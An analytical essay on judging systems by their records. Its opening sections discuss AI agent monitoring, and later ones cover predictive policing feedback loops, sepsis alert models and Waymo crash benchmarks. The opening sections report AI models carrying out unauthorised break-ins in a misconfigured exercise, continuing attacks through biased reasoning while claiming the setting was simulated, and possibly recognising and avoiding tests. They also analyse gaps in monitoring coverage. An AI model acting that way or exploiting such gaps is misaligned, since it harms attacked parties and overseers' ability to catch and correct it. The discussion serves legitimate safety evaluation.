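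Sampling works badly for events this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of the transcripts, it would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) and a 90% chance of missing an incident that happened in a single run. A review after the fact also comes too late to prevent the incidents it finds.

OpenAI's coverage also has gaps. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report, gives METR's estimate that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The remaining 6% to 25% could matter more than its size suggests, depending on why it was left out. If agents with unusual set-ups are both harder to monitor and more likely to go wrong, the monitored traffic will make OpenAI's agents look safer than they are.

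Coverage can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. A lack of alerts during such a gap doesn't show that no incidents occurred.

Human reviewers can also miss problems that a monitor has correctly flagged. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. It found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Staff were struggling with the volume of flags at the time, and a wide search of agent transcripts could easily create the same problem. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million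 transcripts it reviewed, people would have 9,200 harmless ones to check.

Since July, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It has also added a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the known incidents, but it has not yet shown that they can catch new kinds of behaviour.

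### What one transcript says about a model

The cause of an incident can still be unclear after the incident is found. In July, Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind and attributed them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

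The researchers resampled the transcripts, restarting the models from points partway through, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

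The internal research model is the most instructive case. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its newest, was the one that had stopped by itself. When the researchers reran it, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The original record was accurate, but it showed only one possible outcome, and an unusually good one.

Models' visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence, as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can better control what it writes there illustrates.

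The behaviour also appears far rarer in the records than in the experiments. The records contain seven such runs in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The two results are compatible if the failure happens often in a situation that is itself extremely rare. The simulated rates are uncertain, though, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

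Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That seems reasonable for this failure, but the company had not detected misalignment this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its researchers expect that other gaps remain, and they say that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

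### What a clean record says about alignment

Suppose that an evaluator finds no sign in a model's records that it has ever worked against its developer. How far this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the same clean record would be if the model were in fact misaligned. Let π be the probability of misalignment before looking at the records, and let h be the chance that a misaligned model would leave a clean record anyway. If an aligned model always leaves a clean record, the probability of misalignment afterwards is

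πh ÷ (πh + 1 − π)

If π is 10%, the probability of misalignment falls to 0.6% when h is 5%, but only to 9.1% when h is 90%. h can be large because the model may never have been in a situation where it would misbehave, the monitoring may not have covered that situation, or the search may have failed to recognise what happened. Suppose that a misaligned model had a 20% chance of misbehaving at some point, that monitoring covered 75% of activity, and that a search caught half of the misbehaviour in the monitored activity. The chance of discovery would be 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 7.5%. h would then be 92.5%, and the clean record would lower the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 9.3%.

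Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, similarly argues that severe misalignment affecting the general behaviour of the company's own models is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Its first reason is that experience with earlier Claude models makes such misalignment unlikely in the models under review, chiefly Mythos 5. Its other reasons are experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained the new models, and the results of its alignment tests.

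The argument from experience has some merit. Successive models from one company share much of their training, so if that training regularly produced severe hidden misalignment, it would probably have shown up in an earlier model by now. But the earlier models were also less capable, and a model may have a clean record only because it cannot carry out a complicated plan. The argument is also weaker for misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic treats this kind separately and acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that it may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

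Anthropic rates the first and last of its four reasons as making severe misalignment "unlikely" and the middle two as making it "somewhat unlikely", so its conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on combining them. Combining them strengthens the case to the extent that the reasons could fail independently. Suppose a misaligned model has a one in ten chance of leaving a clean record in use and a one in ten chance of passing the alignment tests. If the two are independent, it has a one in a hundred chance of doing both. If the same ability to recognise and avoid scrutiny explains both, that chance could be one in ten, and the second result would add nothing to the first. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

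Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

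METR doubts that h in the formula is small. The two sides nearly agree about how dangerous the current models are, but their reasons lead to different expectations about the next ones. If Claude is safe because its training reliably produces good behaviour, a more capable Claude trained in the same way may be safe too. If it is safe because it could not do catastrophic harm even if it tried, each gain in capability removes some of that protection, and years of clean records from weaker models would be little evidence that a stronger one is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, based partly on their limited capabilities and partly on experience with previous models. The 2026 review relies mostly on capabilities.

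Anthropic's September account of the break-ins, which came before METR's review, partly answers such doubts. In the worst cases among 481 million transcripts, models pursued an assigned task recklessly. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. This is some evidence against severe hidden misalignment, but a model skilled at hiding its aims would be among the hardest things for this search to find. The search first looked for signs of internet access, and a model could work against its developer without going online.

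METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument without checking the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Anthropic also agreed to give METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks, for a separate investigation of those incidents. Preparations for METR's work had already brought the fourth incident to light.

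## How predictions change the record in policing and hospital care

Police forces and hospitals act on a system's predictions, and their actions affect the data they later use to judge or retrain it. A police prediction affects where officers look for crime, and a hospital prediction can affect whether a patient falls ill. OpenAI created a similar feedback loop when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Searching Anthropic's transcripts did not create this difficulty, because it did not change what was in them.

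### Patrols and the records they produce

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send officers. PredPol, one of the best-known programs, uses a method adapted from earthquake models. Each recorded incident raises the predicted crime rate in that area for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on public health data. The predictions differed substantially from the estimates. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent officers back to the same places and disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

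The Markup (2021), a news outlet, points out that the study did not use a police force's actual predictions, so it is evidence of what the algorithm can do, not of what happened in a particular city. PredPol has replied that the algorithm uses no data on race. That doesn't answer the objection, because the locations in police records already reflect where officers patrolled.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the problem with an urn model from probability theory. In its simplest form, a city has one officer and two districts, A and B, each starting with one recorded crime. Every day the officer goes to one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of all records. If the officer finds a crime there, that district gains a record. The other district can't gain one that day because no officer is there to look for crime.

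Suppose crime is equally common in both districts. The first new record is equally likely to come from A or B. If it comes from A, A now has two of the three records, so the next one comes from A with probability 2/3. The chance that both new records come from A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both come from B is also 1/3, so the chance of one from each is 1/3. If the officer had chosen districts by tossing a coin, the chance of one from each would have been 1/2.

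After 100 new records, every possible split between the districts, from 0–100 to 100–0, still has the same probability, 1/101. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a fifth of such cities, one district would end up with more than 90% of the patrols, even though crime is the same in both districts.

Starting with more records makes the outcome less random but no more accurate. With a records in A and b in B at the start, A's long-run share x follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

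x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1)

Ensign and colleagues used two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents. If the two areas actually had equal crime, the first would receive about 62% of patrols in the long run, give or take three points. That is its share of the old records, so the system would preserve any bias in them.

In the model, even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. If a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, B's share of patrols approaches 100% with probability 1. This happens because a visit to B is slightly more likely to produce a record, each record leads to more visits to the same area, and nothing in the model offsets this.

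But with rates this close, the process is extremely slow. Ignoring chance, the ratio of B's records to A's grows as the eleventh root of B's total, so B would need about 31 billion records (9¹¹) to have 90% of the combined total. After 10,000 records, A would still have more than B about 30% of the time, despite having less crime. In a real city with nearly equal districts, early luck and old bias would matter much more than the eventual runaway.

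Patrols concentrate in one area faster when incident rates differ more between areas. Discarding old records also speeds this up, because each new record then makes up more of the total. In a simulation of the two Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and gave every record a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Based on its share of incidents, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share headed towards 100%.

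Residents' reports help a great deal because police receive them wherever officers are patrolling. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%, only three points too high. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. But people presumably report burglaries far more reliably than drug use, and the researchers cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

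### Weighting records by the chance of a patrol

If officers spend 90% of their time in one district, most of the crime they discover will be there. A standard method from survey statistics can correct for this. It gives each discovered crime a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the officer would be in that district. The average weight added to A each day is then

p × λ × 1/p = λ

where λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit to A. The patrol probability cancels out, so the weighted records grow in proportion to crime.

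Suppose the officer works for 1,000 days, going to A on 900 of them and B on the other 100, and has a 10% chance each day of finding a crime in either place. The raw records would show about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, gives about 100 in each.

Ensign and colleagues used a variant of this method, randomly discarding more of the records from the heavily patrolled area. This changes only the data the software receives, not the software itself. They ran PredPol 300 times, each for a simulated year. Its allocation of patrols varied wildly between runs without the correction, but with it the allocation fluctuated around the correct one, though it was still noisy.

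Like the reweighting of chatbot logs, this correction does not work where there are no records, and it works poorly when patrols are rare. If the officer visits B on only 10 of 1,000 days, he has a 35% chance of finding no crime there, and each crime he does find would count as 100. A police force could avoid this by assigning some patrols at random. If a tenth were random, each of the two districts would have at least a 5% chance of a visit on any given day.

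The problem is harder when officers behave differently in different places. Suppose they stop twice as many people in A and so record twice as large a share of its offences. Even if A and B had equal crime, A would still seem to have twice as much after weighting, because the weights correct only for where officers go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered crime does not track true crime. Correcting for differences in officers' behaviour requires outside evidence about crime, such as a survey of victims.

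### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

In the simple urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police see but not how many crimes people commit. This is a case of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and illustrates the problem with small loans, where a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

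Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would approve 700, including 550 of those the officers approved. If 44 of the 550 defaulted, the default rate among the model's choices could be anywhere from 6.3% (44 of 700) to 27.7% (194 of 700). The officers turned down the other 150, so there are no repayment records to show how many of them would have defaulted.

A prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, QRISK3 estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A doctor who sees a high score may prescribe statins, which make the disease less likely.

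Perdomo and colleagues study what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that it has influenced. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that arise while it is in use. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment halves it. If doctors treat each patient with a probability equal to the predicted risk p, the actual risk is

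0.4 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p

This equals p when p is one third, so a model that predicts 33% is stable. Repeated retraining would settle on that figure.

Now suppose the doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. A prediction of 40% leads to treatment, which lowers the actual risk to 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the doctors stop treating these patients, and the risk returns to 40%. Retraining never settles, because no single prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches a form of stability no matter how people respond to predictions. The proof allows a random mix of models instead of a single one.

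A stable model can still be a bad one. If the police send every patrol to district B, all discovered crime will be in B, as the model predicted. In the hospital example, the stable prediction of 33% is accurate under current practice but understates the 40% risk a patient would have without treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without treatment.

### Epic's sepsis alert

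Epic Systems, a health records software company, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers checked its accuracy (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

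At the threshold the hospitals used, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), even though it generated alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. An alert would be most useful when a patient with sepsis has not received timely antibiotics, and the model raised an alert in only 183 such cases.

The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model using billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict what clinicians will recognise as sepsis, including their mistakes.

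Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was low, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Tuning might have helped, and accuracy varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUC of 0.65 across more than 900,000 cases, with very large differences between sites.

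Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether a sepsis prediction model gave clinicians information they did not already have. The model computes its score from the health record, which includes clinicians' orders. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise because of the order. The warning then looks like a success, although the doctor had already recognised the illness.

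The researchers examined 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospitals, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign of poor circulation) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
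|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct is about the same as the share of stays with sepsis, so an alert identified sepsis little better than picking a patient at random. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' suspicions, according to a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

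The figure of 0.47 depends on what counts as suspicion. A lactate test, for example, may be routine rather than a sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. When the researchers excluded only predictions made after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55. The comparison may also slightly understate the model's performance, because the researchers used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, whereas those without it often stayed for days, so their scores had more time to peak. Kamran and colleagues ran additional analyses to adjust for the amount of data. Even 0.55 is far below the AUC of 0.87 from scoring the whole record.

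Epic answered that other organisations had published evidence of the model improving patients' outcomes. The model could do this even if its predictions are poor, for example if alerts make staff more vigilant in general, so comparing predictions with later diagnoses cannot show whether patients benefit.

### Correct warnings that look false

If a hospital acts in time on a model's correct warning, the patient may never develop the illness, and the record will show a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such a model a "victim of its own success" in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

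In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would fall ill without an alert. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital would record if staff ignored the alerts, if they treated every flagged patient and prevented half the illness, and if treatment always worked.

| | Staff ignore alerts | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
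| Flagged, fell ill | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, fell ill | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stayed well | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Alerts that seem correct | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Illness that the model seems to catch | 80% | 67% | 0% |

The model is equally good in all three columns, but it looks worse the more patients it helps save. In the last column, an evaluator who looked only at the record would conclude that the model was never right.

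Staff who prevented sepsis after an alert could have made Epic's model look worse in the 2021 study than it was, but this is unlikely to explain most of the poor result. Alerts can't prevent sepsis in patients who never triggered one, so the model would still have missed 1,709 cases. For its true detection rate to have been 60%, staff would have had to prevent about 1,700 other cases, two thirds of all those it correctly predicted.

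A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. Retrained on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. The record appears to confirm the original forecast, even if the machine would have saved some of the patients.

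Alerts may affect the diagnosis as well as the illness. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version seems to be a real improvement on the first, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits before patients met the sepsis criteria.

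However, the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis went untreated would not count, which is the selective labels problem again. An alert might also prompt precautionary orders for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, who would then count as a sepsis case that the model had correctly predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the results.

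They give two reasons to think the effect was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change much after the new version arrived, and the hospitals already had alerts from the old one. The first reason is only partial evidence, because alerts could change which patients are diagnosed without changing the total, and extra diagnoses could cancel out prevented cases. Despite the second reason, the comparison between versions could still be biased, because the new version was triggering alerts while the old one ran silently. Any extra diagnoses caused by alerts would favour the new version, and any prevented cases would count against it.

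### Retraining on altered records

If a hospital retrains its model on recent patients because accuracy has fallen, the new model can underestimate the risk of going untreated. In the middle column of the table, a retrained model would estimate a 25% risk for flagged patients, although half of them would fall ill without treatment. A hospital that treats people above a 30% risk would then stop treating the flagged patients.

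In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the effects using 130,000 admissions to intensive care in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. They then set each model's threshold so that it caught 90% of the cases it was meant to predict, and compared the models' specificity, the share of other patients correctly left unflagged.

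After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it had to raise many more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. A model can also damage the data used to train another. A model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained after a kidney injury model had come into use. Two models introduced together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

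These were simulations, and their results vary widely because they depend heavily on doctors' behaviour, which is rarely known in advance. Hospitals may still benefit from retraining. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), researchers applied a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to patients from the next six years. Retraining every six months raised the model's average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Much of the deterioration that retraining corrected came between 2020 and 2022.

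The two results are consistent if retraining works well when outside events change the data but badly when the model's own influence changes it. Both causes can appear as the same fall in accuracy on a monitoring chart, so a hospital has to find the cause before deciding what to do.

### Recording what staff did

Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record how they use models to keep future predictions reliable. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls for a system that tracks every patient affected by a prediction. Such a log would let analysts identify the patients whose doctors saw an alert. It would not show why a doctor acted, since the doctor might have ordered the same treatment anyway.

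*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns against using patients who had a score but no treatment as a natural comparison group. Doctors presumably had reasons not to treat them, and those reasons may be related to the patients' risk.

With a log of treatments, an analyst can try to estimate what would have happened without the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give a formula for the share of alerts that were truly correct:

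true share = recorded share − (effect of the model on the illness rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the middle column of the table, the recorded share is 25%. The model lowered the illness rate from 10% to 6%, an effect of −4 points, and flagged 16% of patients. The formula gives 25% + 4/16, or 50%, which is correct. If the analyst believed the model had lowered the rate by only 2 points, the formula would give 37.5%.

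The effect is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how many extra patients receive treatment and how much the treatment helps them. Doctors tend to treat patients who look worse, so in ordinary records treated patients may do badly even if the treatment works. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that someone looks ill. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can test whether such differences remain.

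The method recovered the correct figures in the paper's simulations, but it covers only models that make one prediction per patient and affect care only through alerts. Epic's sepsis model updates its score several times an hour, so the current method does not apply to it.

### Withholding predictions at random

Random assignment removes the need to guess why doctors acted. A hospital can withhold the model's scores for a randomly chosen group of patients, known as a hold-out set, and use their outcomes to check or retrain the model. These patients can still have any treatment their doctors recommend. The hold-out set must be large when the illness is rare. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, a hold-out set of 1,000 has about 50 cases, enough to measure a 60% catch rate only to within about 14 percentage points.

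Holding some patients out of a model's predictions means withholding information that might help them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) considers three ways to choose these patients. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but asking for their consent would probably bias the sample. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random treats neighbours alike but can create a "postcode lottery". Relying on volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data could work badly for everyone else.

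Chislett and colleagues are open to hold-out sets for SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the coming year. They reason that family doctors use many other kinds of information and that a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They reject hold-out sets for Epic's sepsis alert because a delay of minutes could be fatal and patients may be too ill to consent.

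Their objection assumes that the alert helps. Kamran and colleagues' results make this doubtful for the first version, and frequent false alarms may harm other patients by taking staff away from them. If doctors don't know whether the alert helps patients, the case for a randomised trial is much like the case for testing a new drug. The objection is stronger for the second version, which predicts sepsis much better, although nobody has yet shown that it saves lives in the 2026 study's hospitals.

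Another option is to randomise whether the person making a decision sees the model's advice. D'Amour discusses a 2025 method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this and partly solves the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers who see a model's advice and 1,000 to officers who don't. Each group of officers approves 600 loans, but 45 borrowers default in the first group and 60 in the second. Since the two groups of applicants are alike on average, the officers with advice must have rejected about 15 more people who would have defaulted and 15 fewer who would have repaid. The lender learns this without lending to anyone its officers rejected. For a model that decides alone, the method gives only a range of possible results.

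The best time for a hospital to randomise is when it first introduces a model, because it does not yet know whether the model helps and staff do not yet depend on it. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales of a model that predicts emergency admissions. Every site eventually received the model, each at a randomly chosen time. A model is harder to withhold once staff depend on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model without showing staff the scores, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

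## Driverless cars and the choice of a fair comparison

A hospital can withhold a model's predictions for randomly chosen patients, but nobody randomly assigns journeys to human drivers or driverless cars. To find out which are safer, researchers have to compare the crash records of driverless cars with those of human drivers, who use different vehicles on different roads and at different times.

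A crash rate per mile therefore means little until someone chooses which human drivers to compare it with. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 1.95 in the same parts of Phoenix and 6.71 in the same parts of San Francisco. By that estimate, its cars do much better relative to people in San Francisco, even though their crash rate is slightly higher there. Differences in weather, speed, the age of the vehicles, the age and sobriety of the drivers, and the rules for reporting a crash can also distort a comparison.

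### Why deaths take so many miles

In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the distance is

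n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

With C at 0.95 and R at 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it has probably passed 275 million by now. That doesn't settle the question, because the 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Even a car with a death rate 80% below the human one would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant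 result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

The human rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.20 in 2024. It includes motorcycles, country roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's comparisons cover cars on city streets.

Comparisons based on less severe events require much less driving. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no worse than that of human drivers. For reported crashes of any kind, 1.6 million miles would be enough.

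### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record is like that of one driver, so it should be compared with the second rate. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the first figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. *Building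 Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kalra and Paddock's figure has a similar problem, since it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

Waymo also adjusts for location by dividing each city into small areas and reweighting the human crash rates by its own mileage in each. This matters when a service grows. Waymo's early testing in San Francisco was in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars spent more time in dense districts, and the expected human crash rate rose to over 30% above the average. Without the adjustment, the move to denser districts could have looked like worse driving. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, although crash rates are higher late at night.

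The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. The national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes the human record on those look somewhat better than it is.

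### Results from 271 million miles

Waymo's researchers have published several peer-reviewed comparisons. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

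Waymo has since applied the same methods to all its miles up to June 2026. The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance and how many Waymo had. Both figures are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
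| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. Chance hardly affects the human rate, which comes from billions of miles of driving, but a biased benchmark would distort the comparison. The estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out the reduction in injury crashes. No known flaw in the method would cause an error nearly that large, so there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets.

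The serious-injury figure is less certain. Waymo confirms these cases from police reports and labels a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo's cars show a much smaller reduction in some types of crash than in others. They had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. They had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police data omit such vehicles too. If a car brakes suddenly and two others collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves out the car that braked, whether Waymo or a person was driving it.

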